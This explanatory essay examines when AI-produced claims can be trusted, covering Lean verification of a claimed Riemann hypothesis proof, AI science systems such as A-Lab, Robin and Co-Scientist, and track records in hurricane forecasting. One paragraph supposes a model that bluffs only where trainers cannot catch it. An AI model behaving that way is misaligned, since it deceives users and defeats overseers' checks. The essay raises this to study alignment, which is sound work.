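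The Riemann hypothesis is that all zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on one line in the complex plane, apart from some well-understood ones at the negative even numbers. The position of the zeros limits the error in a formula that predicts how many primes there are up to a number x. One of OpenAI's October papers had already confined the zeros to a narrower strip, which limits the error to roughly x^(7/8). The full hypothesis limits it to roughly √x. For x = 10¹⁶, ignoring smaller factors, those limits are 10¹⁴ and 10⁸.

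On 20 November Levent Alpöge, who had announced the Jacobian counterexample in July, released a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) describes a four-page note and an archive of 175,187 Lean files, which contain about 819,000 theorems and lemmas and no comments. Alpöge chose not to publish a prose version drafted with Claude, which had run past 250,000 pages. He wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument.

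Buzzard had published his four questions about AI-written Lean proofs eight days earlier. Volunteers worked through these questions. About a day after the release, the Lean and Mathlib communities declared in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that they had full confidence in the proof.

They could settle the question about the formal statement quickly because Mathlib already contained one. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025) describes the project that produced it, well before anyone had a proof. In ordinary notation it says:

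$$\zeta(s)=0,\quad s\notin\{-2,-4,-6,\dots\},\quad s\neq 1 \;\;\Rightarrow\;\; \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12$$

The condition s ≠ 1 is there because the zeta function has no finite value at 1, while Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere. Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement, and neither Alpöge nor Claude could have shaped it to suit their proof, an advantage few AI-written theorems have.

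Dozens of people compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof. Two separate tools, one of them comparator, confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched Mathlib's statement. Several kernels, including the verified checkers con-leche and con-ron, then accepted the exported proof. The export is plain data, so malicious code hidden in the Lean files could not have interfered with these checks.

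The communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the export. Maier, however, writes that the kernel had accepted every file separately but was still checking the whole export the next morning. He says the last stage of comparator's check was also still running then. Buzzard was waiting for comparator to finish. The announcement may therefore have come a little early, though four independently written kernels had accepted the proof by that morning.

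Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo ran his own check and reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 modules compiled and that Lean's kernel accepted every one. The independent checker nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five final theorems depend. These theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four versions of its generalisation to Dirichlet L-functions, which govern primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. All five rely only on Lean's three standard axioms.

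Rubinstein ran the check with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so Claude helped to check a proof it had helped to find. That overlap matters less because the agent's job was to run standard programs, Rubinstein published the scripts and a log, and Andrew Sutherland at MIT got the same result on his own machines.

Volunteers also derived a familiar consequence from the proof. Write σ(n) for the sum of the divisors of n, and γ for a constant of about 0.577. Robin's inequality says that for every n above 5,040,

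$$\sigma(n) < e^{\gamma}\, n \ln\ln n$$

For n = 10,080, the divisors add up to 39,312, and the right-hand side is about 39,880. The inequality narrowly fails at 5,040. Mathematicians already knew that the full inequality is equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Combining Alpöge's proof with an existing formalisation gave a proof of the inequality, which would have been unlikely if the formal statement had been weaker than the classical one.

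On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalised hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. The number theorist Brian Conrad had been reading it for months. According to Torres, about eight hours after posting it Vakil added that several people had reported problems they had found with the help of AI models. There was already good reason to believe Alpöge's proof even though nobody could follow it, while a specialist could follow Masullo's draft and still not know whether it was right.

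### A proof that people also read

Earlier in November a startup, Physical Superintelligence, had announced a proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture, which Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009. The conjecture concerns a polynomial whose inputs are bits, each 0 or 1, and whose value always lies between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value tends to change when that bit flips. The conjecture says that if the value varies noticeably from input to input, then at least one bit has an influence above a certain limit. This limit depends on the polynomial's degree d but not on the number of bits, and the new proof gives a limit of about 1/d⁶.

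The result matters because the chance that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" is a polynomial of this kind. If the algorithm reads its input T times, the degree is at most 2T. An ordinary computer can find an influential bit, read it, and repeat until the polynomial hardly varies. It can then give the likely answer for most inputs. A quantum algorithm can therefore need exponentially fewer reads than an ordinary one only if the input has some structure, according to Swayne (2026) in *AI-Assisted Proof Settles Longstanding Question About Quantum Speedups*.

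The company's researchers shared the proof with specialists, four of whom wrote an explanation dated within a day or so of the announcement. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), has a main text of about 27 pages, which divides the argument into four main steps and relates each to earlier research. The four used Anthropic's public models while working to understand the argument, so AI contributed to the explanation as well as the proof.

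Aaronson had not yet understood the proof himself, but in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* (2026) he gave two reasons for believing it: the Lean certificate, and the fact that experts had gone through the argument. Lean catches false steps that look convincing, which matters for this conjecture because an attempted proof that Aaronson blogged about in 2019 turned out to be fallacious. Experts are more likely to notice a formal statement that doesn't mean what was intended. However, the two checks don't cover exactly the same theorem. Blanc and colleagues proved a version with a weaker limit than 1/d⁶ to keep the ideas clear, so their explanation alone does not confirm the sharper limit.

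The specialists had a much easier task than anyone trying to read the Riemann proof. They also started before the announcement; Aaronson had known for several weeks that it was coming. OpenAI's papers reached most of their readers all at once.

### Is it enough to know that a theorem is true?

Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician in Montreal, believes results that Lean has checked, but he calls this belief "basically an appeal to authority". In Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), he objects to people treating OpenAI's problems as solved on the day of the release. By his standard, he doesn't know the results are true until he has studied them and convinced himself.

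Friedman describes a proof as a dialogue between someone who makes a claim and a sceptic who resists it. Lean automates the sceptic's role, and Friedman thinks something is lost as a result, because doubting a claim also improves a mathematician's picture of the subject. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who tries to imagine a straight line crossing a circle at three points will fail and come away convinced that it cannot happen. A Lean certificate for the same fact would give its reader the conclusion without that experience.

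Philosophers had this argument about the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976. They showed that every map contains at least one of nearly 1,500 arrangements of regions, and that none of these can occur in a smallest map needing five colours, so no such map exists. A computer took over a thousand hours to check the arrangements, far more work than anyone could go over by hand.

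In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko argued that mathematicians who accepted the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem had changed what they meant by a proof. A traditional proof is surveyable, meaning that a mathematician can go through all of it. Nobody could survey the computer's part of this one, so belief in the theorem rested partly on evidence that computers are reliable, much as belief in a physical law rests on experiments. Tymoczko imagined a brilliant Martian mathematician, Simon, who first proves results that others can check and later announces results that they can't. His colleagues come to accept "Simon says" as a justification. Tymoczko argued that citing a computer is the same kind of justification, but that people had better grounds for trusting computers than for trusting Simon.

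Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people need surveyability to check a proof, but that it isn't part of what makes something a proof, and that a computer simply extends their ability to check. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker argued the same year that mathematicians had always depended on this sort of evidence, since anyone who accepts a long calculation relies on whoever or whatever carried it out.

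These replies are persuasive on whether the theorem is known. Under the strict standard, Aaronson could not say he knows his own conjecture is true, and most mathematicians could not say they know Fermat's Last Theorem is true. Simon is also a better analogy for an AI system that only announces an answer than for one that supplies a Lean proof. Simon's colleagues had only his word, whereas dozens of people reran the Riemann proof with software written by people who had no part in finding it. Friedman's description is still fair, because most readers rely on those dozens of people. Readers' trust is therefore secondhand, as is most trust in refereed papers.

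The replies don't answer the complaint about understanding. In 2005 Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-colour theorem in the proof assistant now called Rocq. It removed most of the remaining doubt about the original programs, but a person still couldn't survey the case-checking. In another 1979 paper, Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to trust a theorem through a social process of reading, discussing and reusing it. Bernstein (2025), in *Papers with computer-checked proofs*, quotes their prediction that almost no theorem would ever get a full formal deduction. AI systems now write millions of lines of such deductions, so the prediction has aged badly, but their concern about unread proofs has held up much better.

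How much this matters depends on what someone wants from the theorem. A programmer who needs the generalised Riemann hypothesis to guarantee that an algorithm works only needs to know that it is true, while a number theorist who wants to adapt the method to another problem needs to understand the ideas in the proof. *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026) reported that mathematicians advising OpenAI called the October release "the beginning, not the completion". According to 金融界, a group of professional mathematicians that was formed to defend mathematics as a human achievement said that nobody had asked for this work, called the release a display of power, and urged mathematicians to stop cooperating with OpenAI. Terence Tao reposted the group's statement.

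### Explaining the Riemann proof

People began trying to explain Alpöge's proof at once. According to his note, it derives from Stepanov's method, which was used to prove an analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for curves over finite number systems and relies on polynomials that have the same zero many times over. Ordinary whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated zero. According to the note, Claude supplied the decisive idea for imitating one, a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. When Maier wrote, nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the proof from beginning to end. According to Torres, Tao ranked it the least "digested" of three AI-assisted results announced that day.

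Rubinstein posted a 164-page guide on 21 November and a 265-page version the next day, both written with Claude and other AI models. The guide covers only the original hypothesis, which it deduces from two estimates and one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over powers of primes. It proves the estimates from published theorems. The hard part is proving the inequality, which the guide reduces to thirteen hypotheses in classical language. It proves none of these outright, though it identifies the facts it takes from the Lean code, and it works through the simplest case in full. A specialist can therefore see the outline of the argument and where the missing proofs belong, but still has to rely on Lean to confirm that those proofs exist.

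On 25 November Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten Lean proof of the same five theorems. The compact edition has about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length, and a more readable edition has about 300,000. The compact edition passed comparator's full check with six kernels in about five hours. At a minute per line, one person could read all of it in about 1,270 hours, or eight months of full-time work, though they could read a line of Lean without understanding why someone would write it.

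Hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on 1 December to hear Jack Thorne speak about the proof, according to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*. Five days after Alpöge's announcement, Aaronson (2026) wrote in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that it already felt like last week's news. OpenAI had just released a proof of how fast the number of steps needed to multiply two large tables of numbers must grow with their size, a question open since the late 1960s. Aaronson expects that explaining and reconstructing the ideas in the Riemann proof will probably take years, and mathematicians have other proofs to digest in the meantime.

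## When can an experiment settle an AI's claim?

People need observations to confirm that a drug slows a disease or that a powder is a new material, because these are claims about the physical world that no proof assistant can confirm. They can test such a claim without knowing how an AI system reached it, as long as the claim implies something observable that would be unlikely if it were false.

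Suppose an AI system claims, without reasons anyone can follow, that a particular bacterium causes an intestinal disease. If the claim is right, an antibiotic that kills the bacterium should cure more patients than a placebo. A successful trial would be good evidence for the claim, because that result would be surprising if the bacterium were harmless. Finding the bacterium in patients would be much weaker evidence if most healthy people carry it too.

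### What makes a test worth passing

The doctors in this example should write down what they expect before the trial starts. If they measure 20 things, such as pain, weight and bleeding, and each has a 5% chance of improving by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one will. If they could choose afterwards which measurement mattered, they could probably find one that seemed to confirm a false claim.

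They should also consider what else could produce the same result. The antibiotic may kill several kinds of bacteria, in which case a cure doesn't show which kind was responsible. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes the general problem as designing a procedure whose possible outcomes distinguish a hypothesis from its alternatives, and notes that relatively little research on automating science has focused on it.

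Finally, the AI system that made the claim shouldn't decide whether a patient has recovered. A doctor who doesn't know which patients took the antibiotic is a better judge.

A failed trial is harder to interpret. The bacterium may not cause the disease, but the dose may also have been too low, the local strain may resist the antibiotic, or patients may have forgotten to take their pills. The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment never tests a hypothesis alone, only together with assumptions about the equipment and procedure. Scientists can test some of those assumptions separately, for example by checking in a dish that the antibiotic kills the strain. If they can't, or if the claim's defenders find a new excuse after every failure, the claim no longer predicts anything.

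### How many confirmed claims are true?

The base rate matters for experiments too, because even a good test passes some false claims. Suppose 50 of 1,000 hypotheses are true. A test with 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate passes 80% of the true hypotheses and 5% of the false ones. Those that pass then go through a second test with the same error rates.

| | True | False | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
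| Before testing | 50 | 950 | 5% |
| After one test | 40 | about 48 | 46% |
| After two independent tests | 32 | about 2 | 93% |

After one test, a confirmed hypothesis is still slightly more likely to be false than true. The second test fixes this with only 88 more experiments, but 18 of the 50 true hypotheses have now failed one of the two tests.

The second test has to be independent of the first. Suppose 12 of the 48 false hypotheses passed because of a fault that would recur, such as a compound that glows by itself in a test that measures light. Repeating the same test would pass all 12 again, plus about 2 of the other 36. That would leave 14 false hypotheses beside the 32 true ones, and precision would be 70% instead of 93%. A different kind of measurement would probably have caught the glowing compounds.

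Two tests can't fully make up for a much lower base rate. If only 5 of the 1,000 hypotheses were true, about 3 true ones and 2 or 3 false ones would pass both tests.

### A competition with sealed answers

Since 1994, biologists have tested computer predictions of protein shapes in a competition called CASP. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what it does. Finding the shape in a laboratory can take months or years. Every two years, the organisers collect proteins whose shapes laboratories have worked out, or soon will, but have not published. Teams receive only the amino acid sequences and submit predicted shapes before a deadline. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the laboratory results.

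In 2020 DeepMind's AI system AlphaFold 2 had a median score of 92.4 out of 100 for predicting protein shapes, far ahead of the other teams. The score is roughly the percentage of amino acids that a prediction places close to their measured positions, averaged over several definitions of "close". Researchers consider a score of about 90 comparable to the accuracy of laboratory methods. Nobody could have followed AlphaFold's calculation step by step, because it uses tens of millions of learned numbers. But a protein has so many possible shapes that luck could not explain the score, and the teams had no published answers to copy.

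Kohli (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, says AlphaFold solved the grand challenge of protein folding. Results from the CASP competition support a narrower claim, that AlphaFold usually predicts the final shapes of proteins like those in the competition. CASP didn't test whether anyone now understands how a protein chain folds. For a protein outside the competition, AlphaFold's score shows only how well it predicted other proteins, and confirming the new protein's shape still takes a laboratory experiment.

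### New materials that may not have been new

A laboratory that makes something for the first time has no known answer to compare it with, so the result depends on how the measurement is interpreted. In A-Lab, an automated laboratory at Berkeley, robots mix and heat powders and record how the product scatters X-rays. An algorithm decides from the pattern whether the recipe worked, and adjusts the recipe if it didn't. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that A-Lab had made 41 of 58 predicted materials in 17 days. Human intervention brought the total to 43.

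In *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (2024), Leeman, Liu and colleagues examined all 43 materials and concluded that none was new. They believed that A-Lab had misidentified most of them and that chemists already knew the rest.

Many of the disputed cases involve disorder. Sodium chloride and potassium chloride can form a single crystal in which sodium and potassium atoms occupy the same kind of site at random. The predictions for A-Lab gave each element its own sites, and a compound ordered this way would count as new even if chemists already knew the disordered version. Leeman and colleagues judged that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably known, disordered compounds. Researchers can't always distinguish the two versions with X-rays, because atoms with similar numbers of electrons scatter X-rays almost identically.

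They also objected to looking only for a match with the predicted material. A chemist who heats X, Y and Z together to try to make XYZ should ask whether a mixture of XY, XZ and YZ would explain the pattern equally well. If it would, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, and even an excellent match is very weak evidence of a new compound.

Gerbrand Ceder, who leads the Berkeley group, replied in December 2023 with further data that he argued confirmed the results. According to Chemistry World, he had no doubt that a human could analyse the samples better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues later acknowledged the concerns about identification and novelty in *Author Correction*. The article's title now refers to "inorganic" materials instead of "novel" ones. According to Northwestern University's Helix, the team had used "novelty"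 to mean absence from its own databases, which were not exhaustive.

What the materials are is still in dispute. *Author Correction*, Briefly's summary of the correction, reports that a manual re-analysis of the X-ray patterns upheld 36 of 40 successes and left four inconclusive. The re-analysis answers the complaint that the software had read the patterns carelessly, but it can't settle cases where the ordered and disordered versions of a material produce nearly the same pattern. Those cases would need another kind of measurement.

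### Drugs that worked in a dish

AI research systems also propose hypotheses for people to test. Robin, a system from FutureHouse, looked for treatments for dry macular degeneration, a leading cause of blindness. It read hundreds of papers and proposed helping cells at the back of the eye to swallow debris (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). It ranked 30 candidates, and the researchers tested the top five on cells in the laboratory. One compound, Y-27632, worked, though an earlier paper had reported a similar effect. Given these results, Robin suggested more drugs. The researchers tested ten, and ripasudil, which doctors in Japan use for glaucoma, did best.

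Robin's own analysis found that ripasudil increased the cells' uptake 7.5-fold, while a human analysis found 1.75-fold. The drug helped according to both, but anyone who had only the AI's analysis would have believed the effect was almost nine times as large (a 650% increase rather than 75%) and would not have known about the discrepancy. Analysts have to choose which cells to count, and Robin's analysis software can give different results when it runs twice on the same data. *Put the Lab in the Loop* gives 1.89-fold for the AI and 1.75-fold for the human analysis, so the gap later shrank.

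Robin had suggested feeding the cells fragments of light-sensing cells, but the researchers used fluorescent beads because they already had them. A drug could help cells swallow beads without helping them clear the debris that matters in the disease. Ghareeb's 2026 note on the paper's publication in *Nature*, titled *Robin*, mentions further validation in cells derived from human retinas. It also describes a second candidate, KL001, which nobody had ever given to a person, but neither result shows that patients will see better.

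Google's Co-Scientist, a similar system, has more published failures to learn from. In *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, Gottweis, Weng and colleagues (2025) had it propose drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and targets for treating liver scarring. Experts chose which proposals to test.

| Proposals | Tested on | Passed | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, mostly with some earlier evidence | Cancer cells | Binimetinib, pacritinib, cerivastatin | Pravastatin, dimethyl fumarate |
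| Leukaemia drugs with no earlier evidence | Cancer cells | KIRA6 | Nanvuranlat, leflunomide |
| Drugs for liver scarring | Miniature livers grown from human cells | Two | One |

Six of the 11 drugs passed, but to credit Co-Scientist with these successes, we would need to know how often drugs chosen without it pass the same tests. The experts also deserve some of the credit, since they picked the first five leukaemia drugs from a list of 30.

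The successes are also less clear than the table suggests. KIRA6 halved the growth of one type of leukaemia cell at 10 nanomolar, while non-leukaemia comparison cells needed 180 nanomolar for the same effect. Gottweis and colleagues describe this 18-fold difference as a possible therapeutic window. But two other types of leukaemia cell needed 870 and 1,750 nanomolar, so a dose that halved their growth would slow the comparison cells even more. The failures are uncertain too. The paper shows nanvuranlat and leflunomide failing on the type of cell that needed 1,750 nanomolar of KIRA6. KIRA6 would also have looked unpromising if its results on that type had been the only evidence.

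Binimetinib shows that tests on cells in a dish may reveal little about how a drug will work in patients. It stopped three of the four types of leukaemia cell at very low concentrations, down to 2 nanomolar. But an earlier clinical trial had found limited benefit from binimetinib alone in patients with a particular mutation whose leukaemia had returned or resisted treatment. Co-Scientist proposed giving it to newly diagnosed patients instead, which is a different claim and needs its own trial. Gottweis and colleagues say that success in cells doesn't guarantee success in people, whose bodies may break a drug down or fail to deliver it to the tumour.

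Their other experiment was closer to CASP. Biologists had discovered, but not yet published, how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread among species of bacteria. These pieces borrow tails from different viruses, which lets them enter new hosts. The biologists gave Co-Scientist a little background and asked for an explanation. Within two days, its top-ranked hypothesis matched their discovery, so nobody who knew the answer had to pick it out of a long list. But the experiment tested only one question, which the biologists chose because they knew the answer.

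### Auditing an AI scientist's reports

Kosmos, an AI system from the company Edison Scientific, looks for discoveries in data that people have already collected. In a run of up to 12 hours, it reads about 1,500 papers and writes about 42,000 lines of code, then produces reports in which every statement cites a paper or an analysis. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) asked scientists to check 102 statements from three reports without seeing the code or papers that the system had cited.

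The scientists supported 79.4% of the statements. They supported 47 of 55 statements based on data analysis, 23 of 28 based on the literature, and 11 of 19 that combined the two into an interpretation. The interpretations are often what a reader most wants from a report, and they were the least reliable part. Because there were only 19, the true rate of support for interpretations could plausibly be anywhere from about a third to four-fifths. Edison also organised the check and selected the reports.

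Edison's team tested two of the discoveries with the company's own data-analysis agent. For each claim, all five runs on the original data supported it. This adds little evidence, because the agent is part of Kosmos and the prompt stated the expected result. The team also ran the agent on data from other studies, which is better evidence because a pattern peculiar to the first dataset probably wouldn't have appeared in the others.

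An independent audit, *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025), was less favourable. It examined three hypotheses Kosmos had proposed about radiation and cancer. For each, it checked how often randomly picked genes did as well as the ones Kosmos had chosen.

One hypothesis was that the activity of five DNA-repair genes before irradiation would predict how strongly cells responded to radiation. The correlation was weak and in the wrong direction, and about 76% of random five-gene sets gave one at least as strong. Nusrat and Nusrat call this hypothesis refuted, but data from only four cell lines could hardly have confirmed or refuted it. Even a perfect ranking of the four, in one direction or the other, would occur by chance once in 12 tries.

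Another hypothesis was that two genes, OGT and CDO1, would predict the response of breast cancer cells. A third of random genes did at least as well as OGT. CDO1 had a correlation of 0.70 across 16 cell lines, which only 39 in 10,000 random genes matched. Nusrat and Nusrat count CDO1 as a well-supported discovery, but acknowledge that they tested it on the same data Kosmos had analysed. If Kosmos had found CDO1 by searching thousands of genes for a strong correlation, it would have found a gene like this whether or not the gene matters. An experiment on new cell lines would show whether the correlation was due to chance.

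The third hypothesis was that 12 genes could predict when prostate cancer would return after treatment. These genes ordered patients better than about 98% of random 12-gene sets, but more than a third of the random sets showed an equally large difference in risk. Nusrat and Nusrat considered this result plausible but uncertain. An audit like theirs takes few resources and can expose a claim that never had support. It can't replace a new experiment, and neither they nor Edison's evaluators ran one.

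### More ideas than laboratories can test

New experiments are becoming the scarce resource in research. For *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. In *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, Hall (2026) reports that about 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as physical experiments and data collection. Hall notes that the survey recruited through online panels, so frequent AI users may be overrepresented.

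A growing backlog doesn't show that AI is producing good hypotheses. Codreanu told Gamble (2026, *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*) that the study hadn't measured their quality, though he suspected that many were worth considering. Nearly half of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Gamble points out that in physical fields, checking the output means doing the experiment.

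*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedical testing with mathematics, where a computer can check many candidate answers at almost no cost as soon as a system generates them. Biomedical tests are slow, expensive and only partly informative. Robots help in some fields, but James Zou of Stanford University told Hall that automated laboratories are limited mostly to some kinds of chemistry and can be prohibitively expensive. Animal experiments are much harder to automate. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) calls validating the coming wave of AI-generated ideas the biggest question for policymakers and science funders.

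A laboratory that can't test every hypothesis will confirm more true ones if it chooses well which to test. Suppose it can test only 100 of the 1,000 hypotheses in the earlier example. If it chooses at random, it will test about 5 true hypotheses and confirm 4 of them, and it will also wrongly confirm about 5 false ones. If somebody can sort the list well enough that 15 of the 100 are true, the laboratory will confirm 12 true hypotheses and about 4 false ones. A system that adds thousands of plausible hypotheses to the list doesn't help the laboratory unless it also improves the sorting.

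### Claims that no experiment can reach

Some tests would take too long or need too many people. If an AI system says that a drug kills fewer than one patient in 100,000, a trial of 1,000 people without a death is almost no evidence. When nobody dies in a trial of *n* people, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the death rate is below about 3/*n*, so supporting the claim would take about 300,000 patients and no deaths. Nobody can wait to see whether a container for nuclear waste lasts 10,000 years. Engineers can heat samples to speed up corrosion, but they have to assume that fast corrosion in a laboratory resembles slow corrosion underground.

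Other tests would be too dangerous, such as releasing a modified virus to settle whether it spreads easily between people, as an AI system predicts. Researchers can study related viruses or harmless fragments instead, but how much they can learn about the prediction depends on how closely these resemble the modified virus.

Claims about events that nobody can repeat can sometimes still be tested, because the events leave traces. In 1980 scientists proposed that an asteroid had wiped out the dinosaurs, largely because they had found unusually high amounts of the metal iridium in rock from the time of the extinction. An impact of that size should have left an enormous crater, and about a decade later geologists identified one of the right age in Mexico. An AI system's claim about the distant past could be tested the same way if it specified where to look for traces.

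A claim about what would have happened cannot be checked against such traces. There is no alternative history in which a treaty prevented a war to compare with the real one, and the same problem applies to the tax reform discussed earlier and to advice about a crisis that will happen only once. A government deciding whether to follow such advice may have little to go on except how often the system has been right about other things.

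## When does a good record justify trusting an answer that cannot be checked?

A good record shows that an AI system was usually right on questions whose answers people could check. It justifies trusting an answer they can't check if the new question resembles the old ones in whatever affects the system's chance of being right, but often nobody knows whether it does.

### How people score a record

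For plain answers, the record is the share that turned out right, as long as somebody wrote each answer down beforehand and counted the failures too. Probabilities take more care. Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they give a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score also rewards forecasts for being informative. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability *p* and the outcome *o*, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

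$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Zero is perfect, and lower is better. Suppose it rains on 10 of 20 days, and three people forecast the rain.

| Forecaster | Ten days, nine of them wet | Ten days, one of them wet | Well calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 50% | 50% | Yes | 0.25 |
| Ben | 90% | 10% | Yes | 0.09 |
| Carla | 100% | 0% | No | 0.10 |

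Ana is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella. Ben is off by 0.1 on 18 days and by 0.9 on two, so his average squared error is 0.09. Carla picks the same wet days as Ben but claims to be certain. She has no error on 18 days but is off by 1 on the other two, so her average squared error is slightly higher, at 0.10.

If every answer in a record is right, the rule used for drug trials without deaths gives an upper limit on the error rate. A system with a 1% error rate has a 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%, chance of answering 300 questions in a row correctly. So 300 checked answers without an error imply, at 95% confidence, an error rate below about 1%, as long as the next question comes from the same population as the 300.

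### The next question has to come from the same population

Open problems don't come from the same population as solved ones. They are open because people tried the methods they knew and failed, so they tend to be harder. They may also be about subjects the record barely covers. Someone also chose which problems to give the system and which of its answers to publish.

These differences can matter a great deal even if the system behaves the same way throughout. Suppose it produces a convincing but wrong solution to 2% of the problems it can't solve, and reports failure on the rest. On a test of 1,000 problems with known solutions, if it can solve 950, it will give 950 right answers and one wrong one. Now suppose it attempts 4,000 open problems, about as many as OpenAI's model attempted before the October release, and can solve 300. It will give 300 right answers and 74 wrong ones. About 0.1%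 of its answers were wrong on the test, but about 20% are wrong on the open problems, so the test result alone would be badly misleading.

The best protection is to check a random sample of the answers that people intend to rely on. This is possible when checking just takes a lot of work, as with the million PDF files, but not when nobody can check any of the answers.

In that case, people can look at answers that nobody could check when the system gave them but somebody checked later. Some of OpenAI's unformalised proofs may eventually provide a sample of such answers. Mathematicians would have to choose which proofs to check without regard to how plausible or easy they look, because checking only the easiest ones would make the rest seem more reliable than they are.

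Understanding how a system works can also justify extending trust from answers people have checked to answers they can't. Nobody checks a calculator's product of two 100-digit numbers by hand, but the calculator repeats the same few operations however long the numbers are, so tests on short numbers are good evidence about long ones. A language model that multiplies without running a program like the calculator's might use one method for short numbers and guess at long ones, and its results on short numbers would not show whether it did.

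If none of this is possible, people can measure how the error rate changes as questions get harder. If the rate stays flat up to the hardest questions they can check, they can reasonably trust the system on slightly harder ones.

### Does reliability carry over from easy questions to hard ones?

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) tested whether training language models on questions of one difficulty helps them with questions of another. It sorted the questions in six benchmarks into ten difficulty levels using item response theory, a statistical method that here estimated each question's difficulty from which other models answered it correctly. Models trained at one level did worse as the gap between the training level and the test level grew, whether the test questions were harder or easier. The pattern held across model families and sizes.

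A good record supports trusting a system on questions a little harder for it than those it has mastered, but this support weakens as the questions get harder. Problems that no person has solved could be much harder for the system or only slightly harder, because the difficulty of a question for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that some tasks that are hard for people are easy for models, and that models struggle with some mundane tasks.

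Stated confidence may not reveal the problem either. The same paper describes a 1977 finding that people become more overconfident as questions get harder, and are underconfident on easy ones. Part of this may be a statistical artefact. If confidence is only loosely related to accuracy, it will vary less than accuracy does, so it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Even then, a stated confidence of 90% on a hard question is still likely to be too high.

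Honesty is separate from getting answers right. Suppose trainers reward a model for admitting ignorance on easy questions, where they can tell when it is bluffing. The model might learn to admit ignorance in general, or only where people can catch a bluff. Either way, it would behave the same on every question the trainers can check, so no record of checked answers could reveal which it had learned. Alignment researchers are looking for ways to influence which one a model learns.

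### Hurricanes, where forecasts resolve within days

Hurricane forecasting is close to the best case for trusting a record. Every six hours, the US National Hurricane Center predicts where each storm will be and how strong it will get, up to five days ahead. After the season, it scores the predictions against a reconstruction of what each storm did. Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast Verification Report*, define a forecast's skill by comparing its error with that of a simple baseline:

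$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{\text{baseline error} - \text{forecast error}}{\text{baseline error}}$$

The baseline predicts a storm's track from the storm's motion and the behavior of past storms, without using the current state of the atmosphere. Comparing forecasts with this baseline helps avoid mistaking a season of easy storms for good forecasting. In 2025, the center's two-day Atlantic track forecasts had a skill of 72%, meaning their errors were 28% as large as the baseline's.

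Google DeepMind's AI hurricane model learned to forecast from large amounts of past data and doesn't solve the equations of the atmosphere. In the 2025 Atlantic season, it slightly outperformed the official track forecasts up to three days ahead. Its lead grew in 2026. Local 10's *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026) reports figures for the Atlantic and Pacific up to 6 September from James Franklin, a former branch chief at the National Hurricane Center. They show that the model's track forecasts were better than the official ones by as much as 30% at five days. *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal* (Lowry, 2026) reports that the model was still ahead in mid-October. Google DeepMind (2026) says the model's three-day forecasts are on average as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

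Three days before Hurricane Isaias hit the Florida panhandle on 9 October, DeepMind's model predicted the time of landfall to within a few hours. The older physics-based European and American systems put landfall too far west and at least a day too late.

People have good reason to trust DeepMind's model on the track of the next storm, which will probably resemble earlier ones. But a good record on tracks doesn't justify the same trust in forecasts of strength. DeepMind's model only matched the official forecasts of strength, and a method that combines several models did better. A European AI model forecast tracks about as well as DeepMind's in 2025, but its forecasts of the same storms' strength were worse than simply using the historical average.

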